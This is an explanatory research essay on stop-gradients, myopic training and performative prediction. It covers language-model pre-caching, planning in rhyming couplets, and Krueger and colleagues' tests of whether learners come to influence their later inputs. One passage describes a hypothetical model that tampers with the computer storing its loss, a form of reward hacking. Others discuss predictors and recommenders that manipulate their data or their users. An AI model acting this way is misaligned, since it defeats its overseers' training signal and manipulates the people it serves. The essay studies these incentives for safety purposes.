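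Inside a transformer, gradients flow between steps unless an engineer blocks them. When the outside world links the steps, gradients don't flow through that link by default. For example, a news recommender's program has no formula for how its readers respond, so it receives their clicks as data. The update compares the prediction with the clicks and calculates how well a different prediction would have fitted the same clicks. This is equivalent to putting a stop-gradient around the readers.

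Treutlein and Hudson analyse the simplest case, a forecaster that announces a probability *p* for an event. The announcement affects the event, so its true chance becomes *f*(*p*). Once the outcome *y* is known, ordinary training differentiates the loss with that outcome held fixed. On average, it follows the first of these gradients:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f(p)}\big[\nabla_p L(p,y)\big] \qquad\text{rather than}\qquad \nabla_p\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim f(p)}\big[L(p,y)\big]$$

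The second gradient also includes the change in how often each outcome occurs. If training leaves out that change, it can settle only where the forecast is accurate after its own effects, so that *p* = *f*(*p*). This holds for the usual losses, such as squared error, that reward a forecaster for stating the true probability. The published version of this work, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), likewise treats such training as gradient descent on an objective with a stop-gradient.

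There may be several accurate forecasts, or fixed points. If a trusted forecaster says that a bank is safe, depositors stay calm and the bank survives, but if the forecaster says that it will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. Small updates converge to a nearby fixed point if, at that point, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the true chance by less than one point. The fixed point that the forecaster reaches therefore depends on where it starts, and the cut doesn't steer it towards the better one. Treutlein and Hudson still prefer forecasters with the cut, since these forecasters report honestly and don't choose among the possible outcomes. But Treutlein and Hudson think it safest to ask only about things that a forecast can't affect.

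### Stable models and optimal models

Treutlein and Hudson's forecaster is a special case of a framework for whole models that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out earlier in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it affects what it predicts. For instance, if a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Each set of weights θ therefore produces its own data distribution, D(θ), and the model's performative risk is its average loss on that distribution.

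A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it causes, so retraining on that data would return the same model. Stability is defined in the same way as myopic weights, with the data in place of the earlier steps. Repeated retraining treats each new batch of data as if it came from a fixed source, so it can settle only on a stable model.

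Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ. The true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's effect. (In their version, a feature of the coin determines whether the bias favours heads or tails, but the calculation is the same.) The stable weight is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the results are:

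| | Weight θ | Forecast of heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's forecast is nearly seven points too high, but the exaggeration makes heads more common, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A recommender that makes its readers more predictable benefits in the same way. Retraining doesn't find this solution because it holds the outcomes fixed, so exaggerating the forecast only adds error.

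The stable model still affects the coin. If forecasts had no effect, heads would come up 70% of the time. Suppose the first model has a weight of 0 and forecasts 50%. Retraining gives a forecast of 70%, which raises the true chance to 74%. Retraining again raises the forecast to 74% and the true chance to 74.8%. With further retraining, both converge to 75%. Stop-gradient therefore removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the model's forecasts still raise the chance of heads by five points, even though no derivative rewarded that effect.

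Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a single stable model when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. Forward bias is similar in that the loss must pull the current weights into place more strongly than the effects of earlier weights push them away. If the loss also doesn't vary too sharply with the data, stable and optimal models are close together, as they are for the coin.

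How close a stable model is to the best one depends on the problem. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the only stable model can be the worst one available. In one example, a model has a single weight θ between −1 and 1 and a loss of ½θ² − θ*z*, where the data point *z* equals 0.75 times the weight in use. On fixed data the best new weight is *z*, so each retraining multiplies the weight by 0.75, moving it towards 0. But once a model is in use, its loss is −¼θ², which is highest at 0. Starting from a weight of 1, the first two retrainings raise the loss from −0.25 to −0.14 and then to −0.08, even though each new weight is the best one for the data it was fitted to.

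Some problems have no stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which the optimal model is ½ but retraining alternates forever between 0 and 1. The data in this example respond abruptly to a small change in the model, as commonly happens when an institution acts on a prediction only if it passes a threshold. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a weaker guarantee for such cases. Common online methods, including gradient descent, can reach a form of stability that applies to a random mixture of models instead of a single one, though earlier results required the learner to deploy many models to reach it.

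The standard theory also makes the strong assumption that the environment has no memory, so a given model produces the same data whatever models came before it (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). This may suit a navigation service whose users cause a traffic jam by all taking the recommended road, but it doesn't suit a recommender whose readers' tastes change gradually. Researchers have developed versions of the theory with memory for such cases. For language models, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports retraining results similar to the original findings on stability.

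### Putting the missing derivative back

A developer who wants the optimal model has to estimate how the data respond. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists performative gradient descent, which estimates the gradient of the performative risk itself. Miller and colleagues instead propose fitting an explicit model of how the data change, then choosing the weights that do best according to that model. Both methods include the term that ordinary retraining leaves out.

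Finding an optimal model is usually much harder than finding a stable one. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, a developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data it brings about and seeing whether it changes. Checking whether it is optimal means comparing it with every other possible model, each on the data it would bring about. A developer who only retrains on recent data is therefore unlikely to reach the optimal model.

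Some common training methods restore the term unintentionally. If the forecaster learns by reinforcement, it tries different forecasts and makes the ones that score well more likely. An exaggerated forecast of heads gets credit for the extra heads it causes. Treutlein and Hudson note that policy gradients, which adjust the probability of each forecast according to its score, lead towards the optimal forecast for this reason. Learning a table of expected scores and choosing the forecast with the highest one does too.

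A discount factor of zero makes no difference here, because the forecast affects an outcome at its own step and the effect is therefore part of the immediate reward. A myopic objective removes credit for effects on later steps, while the supervised gradient removes credit for any effect that passes through the world, including one on the same step. Replacing supervised learning with reinforcement learning therefore brings back credit for same-step effects, even if the objective stays myopic.

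### Optimising through one channel

In *Partial Agency*, Abram Demski treats stop-gradients and myopia as examples of a wider pattern, in which a payoff depends on a policy in two ways but the learner optimises for only one of them. His first example is the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver's strategy affects the result directly, through what the driver does in this round, and indirectly, because an opponent who knows that the driver rarely swerves will swerve more often.

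Training on one round at a time rewards the best action against the opponent's current behaviour. It doesn't reward building a reputation for stubbornness, even though that would change the opponent's behaviour and win more rounds in the long run. When both drivers learn this way, they can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, where each is already playing the best response to the other. This is another fixed point that need not give either driver the highest payoff.

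The same pattern underlies Demski's argument that training gives a predictor little reason to tamper with its later data. Suppose some parts of a network predict one example slightly worse to make a later one much easier to predict. Other parts, which Demski compares to parasites, can benefit from the easier example without doing worse on the first. Meanwhile, the manipulating parts keep losing influence on the first example to parts that simply predict it well.

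Demski acknowledges an exception to this argument. If the same parts happen to manipulate the first example and exploit the second, the gain on the second also strengthens the manipulation. A stop-gradient doesn't remove this transfer. Demski considers the situation fragile, because any other part that can give the easy answer will share the reward. The argument leaves open how fragile it is, which depends on how much the two behaviours overlap in the weights.

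He also doubts whether anything keeps optimisation to one channel in the long run. A training process that ignores a channel can neither reward nor penalise its use, so a learner that exploited the channel might perform better and displace those that didn't. He tentatively suggests that learning produces partial optimisation by default. To learn from feedback, a system has to do roughly the same thing repeatedly, which divides its experience into episodes. Learning then tends not to credit effects that cross from one episode to another.

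A commenter on the post offers the more specific explanation that learning algorithms usually treat their data points as independent. In supervised learning, each data point is a question paired with its answer. An algorithm that assumes each pair was drawn separately can't represent one answer affecting the next question, so its gradients can't encourage the model to use that effect. In reinforcement learning the data point is an episode, and in a repeated game it is the record of one round. On this view, the cut falls between data points.

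Demski replies that independence can't be the whole explanation. Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis, doesn't assume independent data, yet it wouldn't systematically learn to manipulate what it predicts. It scores each hypothesis on its accuracy, regardless of how much that hypothesis contributed to the predictions that affected the world. So a hypothesis that manipulates the data gains no more from the easier predictions than one that merely takes advantage of them. The commenter agrees that independence is only an especially clear case.

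The Solomonoff example suggests that how an algorithm assigns credit matters more than its assumptions about the data. But the hypotheses in that example compete separately, so rewarding one doesn't strengthen another. In a network with shared weights, correcting one behaviour can strengthen another, so the parasites argument is somewhat weaker there.

In a later essay, *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski gives another reason why prediction tends to have the cut and acting does not. Training can always improve a predictor by moving its answer towards what happened, without working out what caused the outcome. When a system learns to act, training has only the result of the action the system took, and has to work out which of its actions deserve the credit and whether a different one would have done better. Any method that does this has to connect actions with their effects on the world,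 a connection that a predictor's training can leave out.

Even a complete cut applies only to training. Another comment on *Partial Agency* describes a model that has learned to pursue a low recorded loss as a goal of its own. It would answer questions well until it found a way to tamper with the computer that stores the loss. Tampering could lower the loss on the current example, so the model could do it without any concern for later ones. Another commenter thinks this is unlikely, because a goal about a location in the computer's memory is far more complicated than the simple goals that training tends to produce. Demski accepts the underlying point and says myopia may be a weaker condition than optimising only through the intended channel.

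## Do language models trained on the next token prepare for later ones?

When a language model predicts a word, attention lets it use the hidden states from earlier positions. Suppose a text begins "The surgeon washed her". At "her", the model can use what it stored at "surgeon" to help predict "hands". If the prediction is poor, the gradient of that loss passes back through attention to the calculations at "surgeon", and the update changes the weights so that the model stores something more useful there next time. Although each loss scores only one prediction, ordinary training therefore also adjusts the calculations at earlier positions to improve later predictions.

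Trained models do store information about what comes later. In 2023, Pal and colleagues recovered tokens several places ahead from a single hidden state, with some success. They used probes, which are small models that try to read a particular quantity from the hidden states of a larger one. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine propose two explanations for such findings:

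- **Pre-caching:** the model computes something that doesn't help with the current prediction because it will help with a later one.
- **Breadcrumbs:** the information that best helps with the current prediction is also what later predictions need, so the model would have computed it anyway.

For example, a model that reads "surgeon" can predict the next word better if it represents the topic as medical. This representation is a breadcrumb because it also helps the model predict words ten positions later. A model is pre-caching if it works out the sound of the last word in a line of verse when that sound is only useful later, for rhyming the next line. Direct terms are enough to produce breadcrumbs, but pre-caching depends on influence terms.

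### The myopia gap

To measure pre-caching, Wu, Morris and Levine define the myopia gap as the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model can reach. In the two-step example from the previous section, with *c* = 0.5, the myopic weight gave a total loss of 0.44 and the best weight gave 0.40, so the gap is 0.04. For a real network, they estimate the gap by training one copy with ordinary gradient descent and another with myopic descent.

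The gap describes what a given design can achieve on given data, not how much a particular trained model sacrifices for later steps. To measure that sacrifice, the paper defines the local myopia bonus, which is how much the total loss would fall if the current steps could use different weights while the model's earlier computations stayed fixed. In the two-step example, if the past weight stays at 0.4, moving the present weight to its best value of 0.6 lowers the loss from 0.40 to 0.36, so the bonus is 0.04.

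The myopia gap can be close to zero even when a model prepares a great deal for later tokens. The model might devote much of its capacity to preparation and gain only slightly more at later steps than it loses at current ones. A small gap together with a small bonus is therefore better evidence for breadcrumbs than a small gap alone.

### A task that requires preparation

Wu, Morris and Levine first built a task in which preparation should clearly help. At each of 64 steps, a transformer receives a random number *x* and a signal that tells it which of two answers to give:

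$$y_n = \begin{cases} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{with probability } p \\ x_n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The two-layer transformer can solve the task efficiently by computing the sine of the current number in the first layer, then reading the last ten stored sines and adding them in the second. But no step's answer depends on the sine of its own number. A model that hasn't computed the sines in advance must work out the whole sum from ten raw numbers in one layer, which is much harder for a small network.

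| Training | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The losses in the table are Huber losses, which resemble squared error for small errors but grow more slowly for large ones. Dividing them by *p* makes the columns comparable, because the sum is the only hard part of the task. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26. The myopic models did little better than that, and no better at *p* = 1.

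Probes confirmed that the ordinary models used the efficient solution. After the first layer, the hidden state held the sine of the current number but not those of earlier numbers, which appeared only after the second layer. The models prepared sines even when later steps were unlikely to need them. At *p* = 0.01, the chance that none of the next ten steps needs a given sine is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

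The myopic models failed even though they shared weights across steps. Shared weights can make a skill learned at one step available at another where it doesn't reduce the loss, but in this task, computing the sine of a step's own number didn't directly reduce the loss at any step.

### Small gaps in ordinary text

The results for natural language were very different. Wu, Morris and Levine trained versions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 4.6 million text sequences of 64 tokens. The loss is cross-entropy, which falls as the model gives the correct next token a higher probability.

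| Model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | 3.26 |
| No access to past positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12. The ordinary model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 3.8%, and the myopic model about 3.3%. Without access to past positions, the probability was only 0.5%. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the reduction in loss that comes from reading earlier positions, even though those positions were never trained to reduce the loss at later ones.

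The locally myopic model, which estimates the bonus, is a second network that takes its past hidden states from the frozen ordinary model, so it can use all of its own computation for the current token. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, which suggests that the ordinary model loses very little accuracy on the current token by preparing for later ones. Both results favour the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

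The gap also varied with position in the sequence. On text from books, the myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start, where there are few earlier tokens to use and preparing for later ones mostly hurts the current prediction. It fell behind as the number of earlier tokens grew.

Wu and his coauthors also compared the two parts of the gradient in Pythia-410M, an open model whose developers released checkpoints (copies of the weights saved throughout training). The sum of the direct terms was consistently larger than the sum of the influence terms. This fits the small gap, although a smaller gradient can still have a large effect if it pushes the weights in the same direction for long enough.

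### Multiplication and filler tokens

Preparing for later tokens helps a model more in arithmetic. Wu, Morris and Levine trained the same GPT-2 design to multiply numbers of up to eight digits, counting an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The ordinary and myopic models were both almost perfect when the first number had at most three digits. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%.

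The researchers then limited the numbers to five digits and varied how many zeros padded them. Predicting a padding zero takes no work, so an ordinary model can use those positions to start on the multiplication. Myopic training doesn't reward this. Padding the numbers to ten digits instead of five improved the ordinary model, which then multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time. The myopic model's accuracy on the same problems fell from 39% to 5%. The researchers suggest that the extra zeros also made it harder for attention to find the relevant digits, which would explain why padding hurt the myopic model rather than having no effect.

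### Larger models, with caveats

To see whether the gap depends on size, Wu, Morris and Levine trained ordinary and myopic versions of eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. From 70 million weights up, the gap grew with model size. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models do, but that pre-caching becomes significant in larger ones.

The trend is hard to interpret because the Pythia models did not start from random weights. The dataset of 10 million sequences was too small to train the larger ones from scratch, so both versions started from ordinarily trained checkpoints, which already contained whatever preparation the models had learned. Myopic training may have left some of that preparation in place, which would make the gap look too small. But the myopic versions also had to adapt to a training rule that their weights did not suit.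 If the larger ones needed more data to adapt, their gaps would look too big. Batch size also fell from 512 sequences for the smallest models to 64 for the largest, which may have affected the trend.

Every sequence was also only 64 tokens long, or a few sentences, so the experiments could not measure preparation that helps pages later. The GPT-2 gap grew as the preceding text got longer. These 2024 experiments are therefore weak evidence of how much a large model prepares in a long document.

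### What shared weights contribute

Myopic descent removes influence terms but leaves transfer, so a position may still compute things that only other positions need. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, measured this separately. They choose a feature, meaning a direction in the hidden state that tracks some property of the text, at one position and layer. They then split the training gradient into three parts:

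- The direct part comes from that position's own prediction.
- The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that read the position.
- The shared part comes from every path that bypasses the position, and affects it only because all positions use the same weights.

The shared part is broader than transfer, because it includes influence terms between other positions as well as direct terms.

In one toy task, a sequence starts with random tokens and continues with whichever token appeared most often. Keeping a running record of the most common token doesn't help during the random part, because nothing can improve predictions of random tokens. The researchers trained models with and without influence terms, and with either one set of weights or separate sets for the two halves. Probes detected the record in the first half least reliably when the model had neither influence terms nor shared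 weights, and more reliably when it had either one.

So a myopic model with shared weights can compute something that its current prediction doesn't need but that may serve a prediction it makes elsewhere. This weakens Wu, Morris and Levine's hope that myopic models might be easier to interpret because everything they compute at a position serves the next token.

The same pattern appeared in a transformer that Rofin and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, but the model still represents them, though less accurately than the others. For these squares, the direct part of the gradient had no clear effect. On the paper's scale, the 95% confidence interval was 0.6 to 3.1 for the pre-cached part and 2.9 to 9.9 for the shared part. Sharing weights probably did more than pre-caching to teach the model about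 these squares.

Rofin and colleagues also trained very small language models on children's stories, again in 64-token pieces. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training, a gap about six times as large as GPT-2's. The two experiments used different data and probably stopped the gradient at different points, so this result may not contradict the finding that the gap grows with model size. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after the model computes keys and values, while Wu and colleagues stopped it before. Stopping it later also makes it harder for the model to learn to read information from earlier positions, which would raise the myopic loss for reasons unrelated to preparation.

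In the story models, probes identified parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well with either kind of training, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching. One feature that did depend on pre-caching was how far into the original story a token came, though the effect appeared only partway through training.

Rofin and colleagues could not repeat the training for a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, so they removed features one at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features at both extremes of this comparison were often related to code or the text's formal structure. The features that mattered most for later positions contributed less to a simple predictor of tokens up to five places ahead. The team takes this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result shows that being able to read future tokens from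 a hidden state is not good evidence of pre-caching, though a feature could help a later prediction without revealing which token the model will produce.

### Planned rhymes

Another line of research looks for plans inside trained models. Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets (Lindsey et al., 2025; summarised in Jacopin, 2026, *Planning or Improvisation?*). Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of that second line. Suppressing those features and adding one for "green" changed the ending, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a different word made the line end in that word 70% of the time, but the researchers found such features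 in only about half of the poems.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a plan must cause the model to produce a particular word later (forward planning) and must shape the words in between so that they lead up to it (backward planning). *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar definition. Being able to read a future word from a hidden state doesn't establish either condition, because the model might not be using that information.

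In the simplest test, a model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, only the largest chose "an" reliably, and the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made a correct "an" less likely, and amplifying them made "an" more likely.

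On couplets, even the largest model did little backward planning. Near the end of the second line, it retrieved the sound it had to match, using the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the sound features there, about 40% of the larger models' lines rhymed with the new sound. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it any easier to produce than the original words did. A few features seemed to be used to plan short phrases, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

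Planning in this sense differs from pre-caching. Anticipating "accountant" helps the model choose "an", the very next token, so a direct term is enough to teach the model to anticipate. By Wu, Morris and Levine's definition, this anticipation could be a breadcrumb. The same could be true of rhymes, because poets choose words that lead up to the rhyme, and a good guess at the rhyme helps the model predict those words. We therefore can't tell which gradient terms produced a plan just by finding it inside a trained model.

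### Do open models plan their rhymes?

Replications in open models have given mixed results. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to detect the coming rhyme in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Within the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model held clearly more information about the rhyme at the line break than at later positions. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning much more widely, in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. It steered the models by adding to their internal activity the average difference in that activity between two sets of examples.

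Jacopin repeated that steering method and confirmed that it halved the rate of rhyming in a 3-billion-weight Llama model, from 60% to 30%, but it made rhymes more common in a Gemma model. The method changed how often the models rhymed without controlling which word they rhymed on, so these results are weaker evidence of a specific plan than the original experiment on Claude.

Jacopin's main experiments tested the line break itself in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. In one Gemma experiment, adding a feature for a new word at the line break made the next line start with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but had no reliable effect on the rhyme. In case he had chosen the wrong features, he then replaced Gemma's whole hidden state at the line break, in every layer, with one from an almost identical poem that needed a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared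 with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be chance.

Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation of it. His models were far smaller, and his findings and the Qwen results together suggest that only larger models plan a whole line ahead. The type of task probably also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before its first output contained about the rest of that output. This information was mainly about the next few tokens when the model generated strings from an artificial grammar, but included much more about later tokens when it had to find a path through a network.

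### When the model's own words become its inputs

Storing information for later predictions is different from choosing words to change what comes next. In pretraining, the text is fixed (this is called teacher forcing). If a poem's first line ends in "orange", predicting "day", which has more rhymes, won't make the rest of the poem easier to predict. Influence terms therefore reward the model only for storing useful information about the text it receives.

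In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, and each token it chooses becomes part of its next input. A common approach gives one score, the return *R*, to the whole answer and uses it to update every token:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R\,\sum_{t=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\right]$$

Here *J* is the average return, *aₜ* is the token at step *t*, and π is the probability the model gives that token. The notation omits any prompt for simplicity. The update makes every token in a high-scoring answer more likely, including tokens that helped only by making later ones easier.

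Suppose a model writes couplets and receives a reward of 1 if they rhyme. It ends the first line with "day" half the time and "orange" the other half, and it finds a rhyme 80% of the time after "day" but only 10% after "orange". The average reward is 0.45, so ending on "day" scores 0.35 above average and ending on "orange" scores 0.35 below. Training therefore teaches the model to avoid "orange". This rewards the choice of first line for making the second easier, which pretraining could not have done.

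The two kinds of influence are separable. Blocking gradients through attention removes the reward for preparing stored information, while scoring each token only on its own immediate reward removes the credit for changing later inputs:

| Training method | Rewards preparing information for later tokens? | Rewards choosing tokens that improve later inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on documents | yes | no |
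| Pretraining with myopic descent | no | no |
| Reinforcement learning, each token scored separately | yes | no |
| Reinforcement learning, shared return | yes | yes |
| Shared return, gradients between positions blocked | no | yes |

The table covers only the influence terms. In every row, the model uses the same weights at every position, so direct terms can still change what it stores or writes at other positions.

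Hanna and Ameisen, citing earlier work by Bachmann and Nagarajan, suggest that teacher forcing may partly explain why planning was weak in the models they studied. If a model fails to plan for "accountant" and predicts "a", the next token it sees is still the document's "an", so the mistake does not make the next prediction harder. A model that learns from its own text has to continue from "a", so it may face more pressure to plan. To test this conjecture, researchers could take one pretrained model, train one copy on documents and another by reinforcement learning on the same task, and compare how far ahead each one plans.

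## Does a myopic gradient reward influence over later inputs?

Every update changes the weights used for every decision, so a learner trained only on immediate results might still learn to change its inputs in ways that make later steps easier. Krueger and colleagues built two tiny environments to test which training methods produce this behavior.

### Incentives and behaviour

Developers often hide an existing incentive. For example, a classifier would score better on its final test if it had memorised the answers, but developers hide this incentive by keeping the test questions out of the training data.

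A learner may not act on an incentive even when its training reveals it. Krueger and colleagues say that a learner *pursues* an incentive only if it acts on it. A news recommender might not pursue a revealed incentive to drive away unpredictable readers because it can't learn which stories would do so, or because it gains more by changing what its readers like. This makes experiments on realistic systems hard to interpret, since a recommender that doesn't influence its readers may just be too weak a learner to pursue a revealed incentive. The two environments are therefore simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

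Hiding an incentive to change people's preferences does not create an incentive to preserve them. Krueger and his coauthors think a designer should often want a system to have neither incentive, because good arguments and new evidence also change preferences.

### A game against one's past self

The reinforcement-learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous action. The reward is 1 if the last action was to cooperate, minus ½ if the present action is to cooperate, minus a further ½ in every case:

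| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns ½ more than cooperating, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −½. The designer still wants the agent to defect, because a learner with a discount factor of zero should ignore the next reward. An agent fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

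The agent can't see its last action. Its whole policy is one number, which sets the probability of cooperating at every step. Call this probability *p*. The last action was to cooperate with probability *p*, and so is the present one, so the average reward and its total derivative are

$$\bar r = p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad \frac{d\bar r}{dp} = +\tfrac{1}{2}$$

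Raising *p* therefore improves the agent's long-run performance, but the myopic policy gradient has the opposite sign. The average reward is *p* − 1 when the agent cooperates now and *p* − ½ when it defects, so the difference is −½ for every *p*. The last action's contribution cancels because, once the weights are fixed, the agent chooses its present action independently of the last one. A past cooperation therefore raises the expected reward equally for both present actions.

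We can see the same cancellation in single updates. Suppose that *p* is 0.5 and that a weight θ controls it through a sigmoid, a smooth function that keeps the probability between 0 and 1, with a higher θ meaning more cooperation. The method in the test, REINFORCE, multiplies the reward by the derivative of the log-probability of the chosen action. Leaving out the learning rate, the four possible updates are:

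| Last action | Present action | Reward | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | ½ | −0.25 |
| Defect | Cooperate | −1 | −0.5 |
| Defect | Defect | −½ | +0.25 |

Some updates favour cooperation, because two defections in a row earn a negative reward, which makes defection less likely. But the average change is −0.125 whether the agent last cooperated or defected, so the agent drifts towards defecting. It does so even if the weights change after every step, because each action still depends on the last one only through the current weights.

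The two derivatives differ by the influence term. If the agent cooperates with probability *p*₁ at the previous step and *p*₂ at the present step, the expected present reward is *p*₁ − ½*p*₂ − ½. The direct term is −½ and the influence term is +1, so the total derivative is +½. An ordinary learner with discount factor γ would credit each cooperation with −½ + γ, so it would learn to cooperate if γ were above ½. At γ = 0, only the direct term remains. Because all steps share one parameter, this negative term lowers the probability of cooperating at every step, and the agent learns to always defect.

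### A prediction whose side effect helps later

The supervised test uses two guesses and no inputs. Both targets are random numbers with an average of zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second target, the first target is exactly zero at the next step, which makes it easy to predict.

Moving the second guess from 0 to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to its expected squared error. It also removes the variance of the first target from the next step's error, so it lowers the total error in the long run if that variance is greater than 0.25. For example, if the variance is 1, guessing zero twice gives an average total squared error of 2 per step, and the manipulative strategy gives about 1.25.

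The learner uses the same weights at every timestep, but it stores the two guesses as separate numbers, so they share no weights. When the first target becomes easier to predict, the resulting errors update only the first guess. The second guess caused the improvement, but only errors on its own target update it, and these pull it back towards zero.

Letting gradients flow through the environment would not reveal this incentive either. The variance disappears abruptly at 0.5, so small changes to the guess on either side of that point don't affect the later loss, and its derivative is zero almost everywhere. To discover the incentive, a learner would have to try guesses above 0.5 and receive credit for what followed.

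A guess can also exceed 0.5 by chance. If the learner adapted so quickly that it just repeated the last outcome of the second target, which has a variance of 1, it would guess above 0.5 about 31% of the time. Those guesses would make the first target easier to predict without showing that the learner had any incentive to make it easier. An experimenter therefore has to compare the learner's behaviour with what noise alone would produce.

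### What plain learners did

Plain gradient learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues report that the hidden incentives were "almost never revealed" to these learners at learning rates from 0.01 to 1. The failures came from population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst of many learners with copies of the best, and from a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards.

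These are toy results from 2020. They fit the derivation above, so there is little reason to doubt them for a policy with one parameter. But a larger model can learn strategies that a single parameter can't express. Hubinger has published code for repeating parts of the game experiment. There does not seem to be a full independent replication, or a version for large networks trained from scratch.

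*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a post by one of the paper's authors, proposes giving the game to language models. "Consequence-blind" here means not acting in order to influence the environment. The post has no results, and its author notes that the test was designed for learning algorithms rather than finished models. An algorithm receives its goal through the reward, but an experimenter would have to give a pretrained model its goal some other way.

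A language model might also cooperate because it is imitating far-sighted people in its training text. Its cooperation would then be weak evidence about whether next-word training rewards influence. A reply to this objection suggests testing the model on material, such as an invented language, so unlike its training data that simple imitation would not help. The reply's author would be particularly concerned by a failure that imitation didn't explain.

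Many practical systems have objectives like those in the tests. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), most deployed recommenders optimise engagement myopically, despite growing interest in training them by reinforcement learning. The paper also likens training a language model on single responses to optimising a myopic objective, if each response counts as one action. The comparison doesn't apply to training in which one score covers a long series of actions.

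### Transfer has no built-in direction

The game is an extreme case of similarity between steps because the policy has no input, so an update at any step changes its behaviour equally at all the others. The agent still did not cooperate, which suggests that strong transfer is not enough to make a myopic learner seek influence.

The formula for transfer explains why it didn't. An update from step *j* changes the output at step *i* by an amount that depends on the learning rate η, the kernel *K* (the dot product of the two outputs' gradients) and the slope of the loss at step *j*. Let *uᵢ* be the rate at which losses after step *i* change as the output at step *i* rises. To a first approximation, the transferred change alters those later losses by

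$$-\,\eta\; K(x_i,x_j)\; \ell'_j\; u_i$$

The first three factors determine the update, but *uᵢ* does not affect it. If the kernel is positive, transfer improves later results when ℓ′ⱼ and *uᵢ* have the same sign and worsens them when the signs differ. Greater similarity between the steps makes either effect larger. So transfer can increase or decrease a learner's influence over its later inputs, and the gradient does not direct it toward useful influence.

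The game can test this if we change the direct effect of cooperating from −½ to some other number, β, and leave the later benefit at +1:

| β | Myopic gradient | Total derivative | What the myopic learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1½ | −1½ | −½ | defects, which is also best in the long run |
| −½ | −½ | +½ | defects, at a long-run cost |
| 0 | 0 | +1 | has no average pull either way |
| +½ | +½ | +1½ | cooperates, which is also best in the long run |

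The later benefit is the same in every row, but the learner's behaviour changes with β. Krueger and colleagues also varied β to separate a systematic bias towards cooperation from randomness and optimisation failures. When β is positive, cooperation doesn't show that the learner takes later rewards into account, because cooperating also increases its immediate reward.

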